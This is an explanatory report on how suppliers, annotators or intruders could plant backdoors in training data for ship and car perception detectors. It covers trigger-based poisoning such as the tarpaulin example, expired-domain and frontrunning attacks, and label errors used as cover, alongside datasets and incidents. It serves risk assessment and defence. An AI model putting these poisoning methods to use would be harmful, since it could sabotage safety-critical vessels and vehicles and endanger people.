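# Backdoors in third-party training data for safety-critical perception systems

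## What is a backdoor in a training set?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present and leaves ordinary performance intact. The trigger is the pattern, object or condition that activates the backdoor, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses. Attackers can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way they want. Some researchers write "Trojan" instead of "backdoor". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on a US intelligence research programme on the problem, uses that term.

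Backdoors matter for perception systems, the software that turns camera images into a list of what is nearby, because developers often train these systems on images that somebody else collected and labelled. In an invented example, a company that makes collision-avoidance software for ships has 80,000 photographs of its own and buys another 20,000 labelled ship images from a supplier. "Supplier" here means anyone outside the developer who provides images or labels, paid or not. The supplier has poisoned 100 of the 20,000 images. Each of the 100 shows a boat carrying an orange-and-white chequered tarpaulin, and the supplier has left out the label that should mark the boat. The company trains its software on all 100,000 images. If the attack works, the finished software misses any boat with such a tarpaulin on deck but reports other vessels correctly.

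### How a detector learns

The core of the software is an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. It learns from annotations, the boxes and class names that people or software attach to training images. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, write each object's annotation as five values, $[x, y, w, h, c]$, where $(x, y)$ is the centre of the box, $w$ and $h$ are its width and height, and $c$ is the class.

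During training, a program feeds an image to the detector, compares the detector's output boxes with the annotation, and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the mismatch. It then adjusts the detector's weights (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset. Formally, training searches for the weights $w$ that minimise $\sum L(f_w(x), a)$, where $f_w(x)$ is the detector's output for image $x$, $a$ is the annotation and $L$ is the loss. The annotation is the only standard of correctness in this sum, so training never checks the detector's output against the actual ships.

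The attacker exploits the training loss, which rises on ordinary images when the detector misses a vessel. On the 100 poisoned images, it rises when the detector marks the boat under the tarpaulin. A large network can keep the loss low on both sets by learning to mark vessels unless they are under a tarpaulin.

Developers score a finished detector by comparing its boxes with annotations held out of training. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses the common rule that a box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the annotated box by at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The developer then uses the counts of correct and incorrect boxes to compute an average precision for each class, which is high when the detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. The mean over all classes, called mAP, is the figure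 usually reported.

### Why the supplier's own test images cannot help

Suppose the company sets aside a tenth of the supplier's delivery, 2,000 images chosen at random, as its test set. On average, ten of them show the tarpaulin, and these also carry the supplier's false annotation. The test therefore counts a backdoored detector as correct when it ignores the boat in these images, and records a false alarm when a detector without the backdoor marks it. This slightly favors the backdoored detector, though ten images in 2,000 barely change the score.

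A more careful supplier delivers a separate test set with no poisoned images, so the trigger never appears and the detector behaves like one without a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe such backdoors as dormant during normal testing. Testing on the company's own photographs has the same weakness, unless one happens to include a chequered tarpaulin and has the boat correctly marked.

### Three aims of poisoning

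Some attackers poison training data for reasons other than planting a backdoor. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three aims in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) makes much the same distinctions.

An attacker may want the model to get worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The supplier could do this by giving thousands of ships the wrong class label. Flipping labels may require changing a large share of the training set, according to NIST, and the damage usually shows in the standard performance figures. That may suit a saboteur who wants the product to fail before release, but not an attacker who needs the software installed on a working ship.

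Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one chosen object or scene, with no added trigger. A supplier that wanted the detector to miss one particular ferry could deliver pictures of that ferry without its bounding box. The detector would still find other vessels as usual, and its overall score would barely change. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". They have a drawback for the attacker, who has to choose the target before training.

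With a backdoor, the attacker can postpone that choice until long after the sale, because any boat can carry the tarpaulin on any day. But someone then has to bring the trigger in front of the camera. NIST points out that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control over inputs at deployment as well as over training data.

### BadNets

NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg with the first backdoor poisoning attack, which they described in *BadNets* (2017). They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. When the pixel was present, the poisoned classifier almost always gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

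The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues is closer to the ship case, because it used a true object detector. The model was Faster R-CNN, a standard design that first proposes regions where an object might be and then classifies each region. They trained it on a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, annotated with bounding boxes and three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). To poison the data, they copied stop-sign images and pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the lower part of each sign, using the annotated box to find the sign and scale the picture. They then changed the class from "stop" to "speed limit". They used three different pictures as triggers and trained a separate detector for each.

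| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest detector) | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The poisoned detectors have about the same average accuracy as detectors trained on clean data, which is why the paper claims they would pass validation. The last column shows a case that would be easier to detect: with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped by 12 points. A developer might notice this drop if they checked each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect from a detector trained on clean data. A buyer who trains one model on a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned images has no such detector for comparison.

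A companion experiment suggests that the sticker did more than confuse the detector by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues poisoned all three classes with the yellow square, giving each poisoned sign a random wrong label. The detector trained on clean data still classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, eight points below its score on signs without it. The poisoned detector classified only 1.3% correctly. They also found three groups of neurons in the poisoned network that were active only when the trigger was in view, which is consistent with a learned exception.

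The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a trigger pasted into training images by computer could work as a physical object, though one photograph is little evidence of how rain, distance or viewing angle would affect it.

*BadNets* does not fully address the risk to a buyer of data. Its attacker is a contractor who trains the whole model for the customer and can change any part of the process. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked, which a supplier of images could not do. The paper also does not give the share of poisoned images in the sign experiment; for the digits, 10% of the training set was enough.

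Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, went a long way towards closing that gap in the same year. Their attacker adds a few samples to the training data and knows neither the model nor the rest of the dataset. Against a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned samples gave the attacker the identity he wanted in more than 90% of attempts. They had in mind an insider, and argued that one compromised member of a data-collection team would suffice. Face recognition assigns one name to one picture, however, so the result does not carry over directly to a detector that has to find and name several ships at once. (They call their attack "targeted" because the attacker picks the output. In NIST's vocabulary it is a backdoor.)

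### Counting poison and counting success

Chan and colleagues define the poison rate as the number of images the attacker has modified divided by the size of the dataset. In the ship example, the 100 poisoned images are 0.5% of the delivery but 0.1% of the 100,000 images used for training. The detector learns from the whole training set, so 0.1% is the figure to compare with published experiments. The supplier chooses how many poisoned images to send but not the rate, since he may not know how much other data the buyer will add. For comparison, 50 poisoned samples among 600,000 is a rate of less than 0.01%.

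The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that a triggered input receives the attacker's chosen label. Detectors are harder to score because one image can hold many objects and the attacker may want the model to mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that is not there, and researchers have not settled on one way of counting.

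*BadDet+* (2026) counts attack successes per object. Its tests put the trigger on one object at a time, and for attacks that change an object's class, the success rate is the share of those objects for which the detector reports the attacker's class. *DETOUR* (2026) counts successes per image, and a misnaming attack succeeds if at least one box in the image gets the wrong class the attacker chose. If a harbour scene has ten triggered boats and the detector misnames one, the per-image count is a complete success, while the per-object rate is 10%, assuming the same outcome when each boat is tested separately. For disappearance attacks, the per-image count is stricter because *DETOUR* requires every object of the chosen class in the image to go undetected. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines success.

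A detector can draw two boxes around the same boat, one labelled "buoy" and the other "boat". If the attacker wanted "buoy", the attack counts as a success, even though the collision-avoidance software still receives the correct detection. *BadDet+* therefore also reports the true detection rate, the share of poisoned objects whose original class the detector still finds. An attack with a high success rate and a high true detection rate has added a false detection without removing the true one.

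### What the attacker can and cannot do

NIST lists six capabilities that an attacker might have against a predictive model. A malicious data supplier has one of them in full, control over part of the training data. He also controls the labels if he sells the images already annotated, rather than leaving that to the buyer. He has limited control over the images the model receives in use, since he can hang a tarpaulin on a boat but cannot alter the pixels in the ship's camera feed. He cannot change the model or its source code, or send the model trial images to see how it responds.

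Luo and colleagues call this setting "poison-only". Their attacker neither knows nor controls the loss function, the training schedule or the structure of the model. They consider this the hardest setting for an attacker and the one that fits the most real situations. Chan and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset and has no access to training. A commercial supplier may know somewhat more than the attackers in these papers, because he can learn from the order which classes the buyer cares about and what kind of scenes the software will face.

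Other parts of the supply chain give an attacker more direct access. Someone who publishes pretrained weights, which developers download and adapt, can deliver a model with a working backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Someone who tampers with a software package, or hides executable code in a shared model file of the kind Reese and colleagues describe, can attack the developer's computer and needs no training images.

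## Where do developers get their data, and has any of it been tampered with?

The tarpaulin attack requires control of both the images and their annotations, which a supplier of labelled images has. But developers also record their own images, download public ones and hire people to draw the bounding boxes, and many of the people involved can change only the images or only the annotations. An attacker's options therefore depend on where they work in the supply chain.

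Researchers in Gothenburg have twice interviewed engineers in the car industry about these chains. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company between December 2021 and April 2022. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews with people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. Their *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) catalogues 18 kinds of annotation error, but it lists the same participants, so the two 2025 papers count as one body of evidence. All three papers are about unclear instructions and honest mistakes, not sabotage, but they show how closely people monitor the data.

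### A company's own recordings

Sea Machines Robotics, which develops perception technology for vessels, built its own ship dataset. Kaur, Aziz and colleagues describe in *Sea Situational Awareness (SeaSAw) Dataset* how the company ran five types of camera on six vessels in the United States and Europe from 2018 to 2022 and gathered 179 terabytes of raw images. A ship's 4G or satellite link cannot carry that much data, so the company carried it off each vessel to an internet-connected computer and uploaded it to Google's cloud, where software picked out frames worth annotating. The finished dataset has 1.9 million images showing 14.6 million objects.

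Even these images passed through several places where someone could have altered them, including the onboard storage, the upload computer and the cloud account. An attacker at this stage is an intruder or a dishonest employee.

An intruder may need little more than a USB device to tamper with stored training data. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tested the camera software of an uncrewed Royal Navy boat that the University of Plymouth operates. The software takes over when the boat loses contact with its human operator. To poison the model, they wrote a program that alters stored training data and delivered it with a USB device that poses as a keyboard. Most of the antivirus products they tried did not detect the program, which does none of the things those products look for, such as opening a connection for a remote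 attacker. The program assumes that the training data is in a common file format and all in one place, which will not be true everywhere.

Cloud storage can expose developers' files to more outsiders. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz reached other customers' private files on an AI platform run by SAP. Wiz found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The researchers reported the weaknesses and did no harm, but the same access would have let an attacker change a model.

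Some companies also pay others to record data. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that an outside firm did the driving and collected the data. Such a firm could put a real tarpaulin on a real boat and photograph it as often as it liked. If somebody else then honestly draws a box around the boat, the detector learns nothing false about tarpaulins. The recording firm would need a clean-label attack, in which every altered image still has a label that looks correct to a person.

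### Public datasets and scraped images

A developer without boats to photograph ships from can start with images that other people have published. Kaur and colleagues list several ship datasets of this kind. The images in McShips and some of those in GLSD were collected by web crawling, and the two million images in Marvel come from the Shipspotting website. The photographers had no contract with the people who compiled the datasets, or with any company that later trains a product on them.

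Anyone can compile a dataset, and the compiler controls both the pictures and the boxes that label them, whereas someone who posts a photograph controls only the picture. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a popular data-sharing site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, or hosts a poisoned copy of a well-known dataset on another site and passes it off as the original. They are defence researchers working on network intrusion detection, but neither trick depends on the kind of data. They note that armed forces, like other specialised users, may have to use open data because good labelled data is scarce, even though they must also assume an advanced adversary.

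The Plymouth team combined scraped images with images it collected, and labelled them all in-house. Walter and colleagues think this made sabotage less likely, though they do not rule it out. They also expect that developers of larger models may need outside help creating data. The team's software was a prototype that used a single model and stopped for any object ahead. A company that has to distinguish a dozen kinds of vessel in all weathers needs far more bounding boxes than a university team can draw.

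Scraped pictures can also be replaced after a collection's compilers have looked at them. A collection of several billion pictures is too big to hand over, so its compilers publish a list of web addresses and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. Months or years may pass between the compilers looking at a picture and a developer downloading it. In that time the website's owner may let the domain name expire, and whoever buys it can put a different picture at the old address.

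In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe a split-view attack, in which the compiler of a dataset and the developer who later downloads it see different content at the same web address. They bought expired domains that popular image datasets pointed to. According to Carlini, in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the purchases gave them control over 0.01% of each dataset. For LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. He said he could have poisoned the training data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. The programme committee that reviewed the 2023 paper for a 2024 security conference agreed that an attacker could poison a substantial part of such a dataset at reasonable cost.

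The face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues needed an even smaller share, so 0.01% is enough to worry about. A ship detector is a harder target for this method, though. Someone who buys an expired domain gets only the addresses that were on it, and few of those will have held pictures of ships. The buyer also cannot edit the annotations, which stay with the published list, but could get around this by replacing a harbour photograph with a copy that includes an extra boat with a tarpaulin on deck. The list would have no box for that boat. The list's compilers can block the swap by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file next to its address, if developers check it.

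The paper also describes a "frontrunning" attack on datasets built from periodic copies of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before the copy is due. Other editors may soon undo it, but the copy keeps the poisoned version.

### Annotation firms

Sea Machines recorded every image itself, then sent selected frames to Scale AI, an outside annotation company. Kaur and colleagues say the frames went out in batches of 50 to 100, taken one second apart, and Scale AI's annotators drew a box around each object and assigned it one of 12 classes. A company that records all its own images may therefore still rely on outsiders for all its annotation. In the ship example, the 80,000 photographs the company took itself may be hardly safer than the 20,000 it bought.

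An annotator can delete boxes but, unlike the recording firm, cannot add a trigger to the scene by hanging a tarpaulin on a boat. Instead, he can choose something that already appears in a number of the pictures and leave out the boxes there. Walter and colleagues mention research on backdoors of this sort, in which the attacker changes only the labels and uses a combination of object classes as the trigger. The attacker does not need to own the annotation firm. Høyheim and colleagues suggest infiltrating or bribing one.

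Tampering may be hard to notice because annotations can already be inconsistent. Heyn and colleagues found that carmakers were handing more and more annotation to outside companies, often without clear written requirements. One engineer described objects of the same type that were given one class in one image and another class in the next, because hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently. The 25 people from the industry to whom the researchers presented their findings ranked inconsistent annotation as the most pressing annotation problem.

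Three years later, little had changed. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that defining annotation rules was "mostly an ad hoc process" that evolved alongside data collection. The carmaker's requirements pass through several companies before they reach the annotators, and another interviewee said they were incomplete or altered by then. Annotators often do not know what the images are for. Guidelines can also be too long to follow, and an expert at an annotation company argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages of them.

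Cost-cutting weakens supervision of annotation. The interviewees said that annotation is low-paid work that does not attract specialists and that staff turnover is high, which should make it fairly easy for an attacker to get hired. Companies that outsource to save money lose some oversight. A quality expert at an annotation company reported a cut in manual checks from 10% to 5%. This single account shows that such cuts happen, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

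Suppose the ship company hand-checks 5% of the 20,000 images it bought. Those 1,000 images would include, on average, five of the hundred poisoned ones. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said annotation companies aim for 95% accuracy. If one image in twenty contains an honest mistake, the sample would also include about 50 of those. The five boats without boxes would look like ordinary errors unless the reviewer noticed that all five had the same tarpaulin.

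Even a reviewer who spotted the pattern might not suspect an attack. An expert at the annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues about subsets of data with systematically wrong labels, giving red cars as an example, and said supervisors might have interpreted the rules differently. Reese and colleagues also use a red car to illustrate "semantic" backdoors, in which the attacker picks something that occurs naturally in images and mislabels a small share of the images that contain it. The mistake and the attack could produce the same data, and the detector would learn the same thing from either.

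Annotation firms increasingly have a model propose bounding boxes and ask people to correct them. One interviewee said annotators trusted these tools too much and simply approved their output. An attacker who can change the model could corrupt the labels without bribing anyone.

### Data vendors and component suppliers

In the ship example, the supplier is a commercial vendor that sells annotated images. The vendor may have scraped or bought the images and hired another firm to annotate them. The buyer's contract then covers only the last step in the supply chain.

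Buyers have few ways to judge an annotation vendor. Heyn and colleagues concluded that a company cannot assess how reliable bought annotations are unless it knows how the annotators worked, and it depends on the annotation company to explain that. Offers are also hard to compare because, as a quality expert complained to Saeeda and colleagues, there is no common benchmark for annotation providers. Buyers can compare prices, but that favours the vendors that spend least on checking.

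Many manufacturers never handle the training data, because they buy the perception system as a component. In the car industry, "tier 1" suppliers deliver whole systems, such as perception sensors, to the carmaker, and "tier 2" suppliers deliver parts and software to tier 1. A poisoned image might enter at a tier 2 annotation firm and reach the carmaker two contracts later, only as changes to the weights of a trained network. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that a normal supplier regards development details as intellectual property, so it shows them to its customer only at joint reviews on its own premises.

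Small developers also use third-party components, some of them free. The Plymouth team built its detector on YOLOv8, an open-source model that the company Ultralytics publishes with pre-trained weights. Walter and colleagues note that many governments and international organisations consider Ultralytics reputable, but that a supply-chain attack is still possible. They also found no policy or risk assessment for attacks on the boat's AI. Plymouth and Sea Machines are only two cases, and a typical maritime developer may get its data differently.

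Heyn and colleagues found carmakers moving away from the usual arrangement, in which the customer specifies what it wants and picks a supplier to deliver it, towards partnerships that share responsibility for quality. One carmaker had deliberately not chosen the cheapest bidder, or the one with the best accuracy, because it wanted a supplier it could work with. The carmaker still had its own duty to meet. Another employee said the company had to prove due diligence in case of a lawsuit, including what data the supplier had used, and that it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

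To prove that, the company needs records, which are often poor. The head of research at a tier 1 supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that his team could not trace problems to particular versions of the annotations. Such a team could not find out who had removed a box from an image, or when.

### Known incidents

In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the expired domains, Carlini (2023) counted about 6,000 papers about attacks on machine learning and "almost no 'real' attacks". His own experiment was also a demonstration, in which he and his colleagues bought the domains to show that an attacker could.

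Reese et al. and Walter et al. mention several incidents and demonstrations that come closer. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov describes another, in which the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites tried to make chatbots repeat its propaganda.

| Case | What happened | How it differs from a backdoor in supplied data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Attackers manipulated what it learned after release | The data came from users, and there was no hidden trigger |
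| Gmail's spam filter | Spammers gradually changed their methods to shift what the filter let through | The spammers worked through the filter's normal input |
| PoisonGPT | Researchers showed that a lookalike name could trick people into downloading an altered model | They tampered with a finished model |
| Shared model files | Attackers put models that run malicious code on a public repository | The code attacks the computer and needs no training data |
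| ByteDance | An intern allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code | An insider interfered with the training process |
| Pravda network | Websites published propaganda, and chatbots later cited them | The text was on the open web, and the aim was to spread it widely |

The Pravda case comes closest to deliberate poisoning of other people's training data, but a chatbot that cites a website may have looked it up while answering instead of drawing on its training data.

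Several of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues collected are thefts. Former Tesla engineers, for instance, were accused of taking the company's Autopilot code to a new employer in China. So people with access to valuable AI systems do abuse that access, though so far theft seems more common than sabotage.

Surveys of companies might reveal attacks that never reached the news. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues as evidence that attacks on AI systems may already have happened outside the laboratory. But they are referring to "adversarial AI" in general, which for them includes stealing a model and fooling it with a doctored input as well as poisoning, so their remark doesn't establish that anyone poisoned a company's training data.

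Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". None of the cases above contradicts this. On that evidence, no backdoor has been publicly confirmed to have reached a working ship, vehicle or industrial machine through a supplied dataset.

Reese and colleagues mention that their programme used its own detection methods to test models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was. The tests would not have covered private perception models, such as a shipping company's own detector. The programme also found that methods which look for odd statistics in a model's weights become much less effective on large, complex models.

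A backdoor causes no incident until someone triggers it, and even then the failure may not look like an attack, because detectors also miss boats for reasons such as glare or fog. To show that a particular miss came from a backdoor, an investigator would need the model, the training images and a record of who had annotated them. The pattern of failures alone would not prove it, because models also learn false shortcuts from data that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that fails on chequered tarpaulins might have learned this from a supplier's fraud or from a few careless annotators.

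The lack of known cases is still some evidence that criminals don't routinely use poisoned datasets, since some would probably have come to light by now, as the malicious model files did. The method is slow and uncertain for anyone who wants quick money, because the supplier has to win the order, wait for the buyer to train and install the product, and then get a tarpaulin in front of the right camera. It makes more sense for a state that wants to be able to disable another country's vessels at a time of its choosing, and that state would have good reason to leave the backdoor unused until then.

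## Why is a maritime dataset hard to check?

The ship company could test its 20,000 bought images by comparing them with pictures it already trusts of the same kinds of vessel in similar waters and weather, but such pictures are hard to find. Moosbauer, König and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Object Detection in Maritime Environments* that ship detection, unlike car detection, had no sufficiently comprehensive public benchmark.

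### Few pictures to compare with

Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer (2025), in *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation*, looked for public datasets from 2015 to October 2024 that could help an uncrewed vessel navigate. After leaving out aerial views and purely synthetic collections, they found only 25 with at least 1,000 images and manually verified annotations.

Thirteen of the 25 datasets have fewer than 12,000 images, and only two have more than the company's own 80,000. The larger, Marvel, has 1.6 million photographs but no bounding boxes, so a detector cannot learn from it directly. The other, GLSD, has about 153,000 images, but the survey describes it as a doubtful choice for guiding a vessel. The 25 datasets are also not independent of each other. SMD-plus, ABOships-PLUS and MaSTr1478 are revised or enlarged versions of other datasets on the list, and MODS merges three more.

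Ten of the datasets each cover a single area, such as the Grand Canal in Venice, the port of Split or one sightseeing boat's route out of Turku. Many show ships from viewpoints that a navigation system would not have. The 31,455 images in SeaShips, for example, come from shore cameras around one Chinese island. *Multi-modal Perception Dataset of In-water Objects* (2024) notes that most maritime datasets come from stationary platforms, and that one significant dataset from an onboard camera is not public.

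*MASS-LSVD* (2025), which presents 64,263 images from the cameras of one Chinese training ship, still describes large public datasets for ship detection as "extremely scarce". The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, from Germany's hydrographic agency (BSH), attributes the shortage to the time and money needed to collect the data. Coverage of objects other than ships was worse. According to BSH, nobody had published an adequate annotated dataset of buoys, obstacles and navigation aids until 2023.

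Many of the studies reviewed in *A survey on maritime perception datasets and technologies for autonomous surface vessels* (Han, Lee et al., 2026) introduced a dataset together with a perception model. These teams use the dataset partly to show that their model works, so they probably have little incentive to audit it afterwards.

The shortage gives the company a reason to buy images and leaves it with little to check them against. Both effects help a dishonest supplier, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it. The company has 80,000 photographs of its own, but it presumably bought the other 20,000 because its own lacked certain vessels, places or weather. It would therefore have the fewest photographs to compare with the bought images it needs most.

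### Pictures without a history

A buyer who cannot compare the pictures could check their provenance, the record of who captured, labelled, changed and passed on the dataset. For public maritime data, this record often has little detail. The comparison of 25 datasets by Jungbauer and colleagues names a camera for ten, lists only "multiple" for another ten, and gives no camera information for five.

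The gaps are worst in the most varied datasets. Nine of the 25 cover more than four separate areas. Seven of those nine have "multiple" listed as their camera and include images from the internet. The other two are of limited use for training a ship detector because most colour images in VAIS are smaller than 224 by 224 pixels and MU-SID marks only the horizon. A developer who wants ships from many parts of the world therefore ends up with pictures whose photographers are mostly unknown.

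The survey describes how several of these collections came together:

| Dataset | Images | Where the images came from |
|---|---|---|
| MariShipSeg-HEU | 3,560 | About 10% from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, 25% from the Venice dataset MarDCT, the rest from the internet |
| MariShipInsSeg | 4,001 | About 60% from the internet, 5% from SeaShips, the rest from two general-purpose datasets |
| LaRS | 4,006 | Online videos, the compilers' own footage and existing maritime datasets |
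| MODS | 24,090 | A merger of MODD, MODD2 and the Singapore Maritime Dataset |
| MVDD13 | 35,474 | A camera on an uncrewed boat, plus warships from ShipSpotting and MarineTraffic |
| GLSD | 152,576 | Harbour surveillance cameras in China, plus web crawling |

Datasets also change names. Jungbauer and colleagues call the first one MariShipSeg-HEU in their table and SmartShip Object Detection-HEU in their text. *An Annotated and Classified Maritime Dataset aimed at Machine Learning* (Duarte, Pereira and Pinto, 2022) describes a collection that draws on the Singapore Maritime Dataset, SeaShips and a set of boat pictures from Kaggle. The paper credits all three, but a less careful compiler could leave the credits out, and a buyer would then think the whole dataset was new. If someone tampered with the Singapore images early on, copies could by now be in at least four other collections.

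Honest compilers also edit images, so signs of editing are weak evidence of an attack. MariShipSeg-HEU includes 745 images with artificially added fog. Some GLSD images have watermarks, painted elements or mosaic patterns, which the dataset's compilers defend as a way to mimic real-world noise. Iancu, Soloviev and colleagues (2021) blurred every face their software found in the Turku dataset, which they describe in *ABOSHIPS*.

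Rare vessels are a problem when training a detector, and one remedy is to edit the images by copying these vessels from some and pasting them into others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset*, did this automatically during training. With one version of their detector, the average precision for kayaks rose from 0.01 to 0.23. They also mention an earlier team that pasted ships from the Marvel dataset into the Singapore images. A supplier who pasted a boat with a tarpaulin into a harbour scene would be using a normal technique, and could say so if the buyer noticed the edges of the pasted boat.

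Simulated images have no photographer, and no time, place or camera for a buyer to verify. The buyer can still ask which program made them and with what settings. *SimuShips* (2022) contains 9,471 such images, and adding them to real photographs raised recall, the share of objects the detector finds, by 2.9%.

Even real recordings can become hard to trace once they are compiled into a dataset. Compilers usually extract still frames from video, discard most of them and rename the rest. Jungbauer and colleagues could not measure how far the datasets favour particular regions or vessel types, because most of the diverse ones mix sources and lack consistent location data. Some datasets keep better records, such as MU-SID, which includes wind and sea conditions from weather stations, and FVessel, which pairs each of its videos from the Yangtze with the ships' own position broadcasts.

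### The Singapore Maritime Dataset

The Singapore Maritime Dataset shows how long ordinary errors can survive in widely used data. Dilip Prasad filmed it around Singapore between July 2015 and May 2016, and student volunteers annotated it, according to the dataset's page, *Singapore Maritime Dataset(SMD)*. The accompanying paper appeared in 2017. The dataset became the most cited of the older datasets in the survey by Jungbauer and colleagues.

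In 2019 Moosbauer and colleagues examined the annotations. Where one vessel partly hid another, some boxes covered only the visible part and others covered an estimate of the whole. Some boxes also included a lot of background. Each object keeps the same number from frame to frame, so the researchers could check whether its class label stayed the same. For about 9% of objects, the label changed at least once. The researchers therefore ignored the ten classes and trained their detectors only to separate objects from background.

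Three years later Kim and colleagues corrected the annotations and published the result as SMD-plus. They found boxes that were too loose or too tight and similar-looking boats with different classes, and blamed these errors on the volunteers' lack of expertise. They tightened boxes, merged "boat" with "speed boat", reclassified many wrongly labelled ferries and dropped two classes.

| Class | Objects in the original | Objects in SMD-plus |
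|---|---|---|
| Boat (including speed boat) | 9,460 | 14,021 |
| Vessel/ship | 117,436 | 125,872 |
| Ferry | 8,588 | 3,431 |
| Kayak | 4,308 | 3,798 |
| Buoy | 3,065 | 3,657 |
| Sail boat | 1,926 | 1,926 |
| Other | 12,564 | 24,993 |
| Flying bird and plane | 650 | removed |
| Total | 157,997 | 177,698 |

The original's tenth class, "swimming person", was empty. On these figures, the correction added almost 20,000 labelled objects. But Jungbauer and colleagues report 192,980 objects in the original, which would mean that the correction removed about 15,000. Iancu and colleagues report the same number of objects, but in 17,450 images instead of the survey's 20,367. Moosbauer and colleagues' figures add up to 157,668 objects in 20,367 images, close to Kim and colleagues' total. None of these papers explains the discrepancy. A developer checking whether a downloaded copy was complete would not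 know which total to expect.

The added objects matter because the tarpaulin attack depends on missing boxes. Part of the increase comes from newly annotated videos. Only 40 of the 51 colour videos had annotations when Moosbauer and colleagues examined them, while SMD-plus covers all 51. The eleven extra videos account for about 11,000 objects, which leaves a net gain of roughly 8,000 in videos the volunteers had already annotated. Kim and colleagues mention adding missing boxes only for kayaks, a class whose object count fell. Most likely, the volunteers had left out thousands of boxes, and users of the dataset trained models on the incomplete labels for about five years.

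The number may come from only a few overlooked boats, because the same vessels appear in frame after frame. The whole dataset, including its infrared videos, shows at most 534 different objects. If a volunteer overlooks one boat throughout a 500-frame clip, 500 boxes are missing. Sixteen such boats would explain the entire gain.

After the correction, detectors that only had to find objects scored between 0.85 and 0.90 in average precision, up from 0.70 to 0.77 on the original. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that their boxes are better, but some of the gain may come from changes to the test, since they also corrected the annotations used for scoring and divided the videos differently. A developer who used the original would have got a mediocre score without knowing how much of the shortfall came from the volunteers' annotation errors. If a backdoor had made the detector miss a few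 boats, the effect would have been hard to notice in that score.

In January 2026 the dataset's own page still offered the original annotations, with no mention of the errors or of SMD-plus, the corrected version.

### Honest mistakes as cover

Ordinary label errors can hide deliberate ones in ship datasets, as they can in the car industry. It is conjecture that anyone has used maritime label errors this way, but both the errors and the tolerance for them are well documented. *Re-annotation of training samples for robust maritime object detection* (2022), for example, reports how well its correction method works on training data with 50% noise.

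Some maritime datasets deliberately leave boats unlabelled. When a MarDCT image shows several boats, only the one nearest the centre has a label. VAIS excludes bounding boxes smaller than 200 pixels in area, and ABOships-PLUS excludes objects smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. When someone merges such datasets, they may not include these rules with the images. Without them, a reviewer who finds an unlabelled boat cannot tell whether an annotator missed it, followed a rule or omitted it maliciously.

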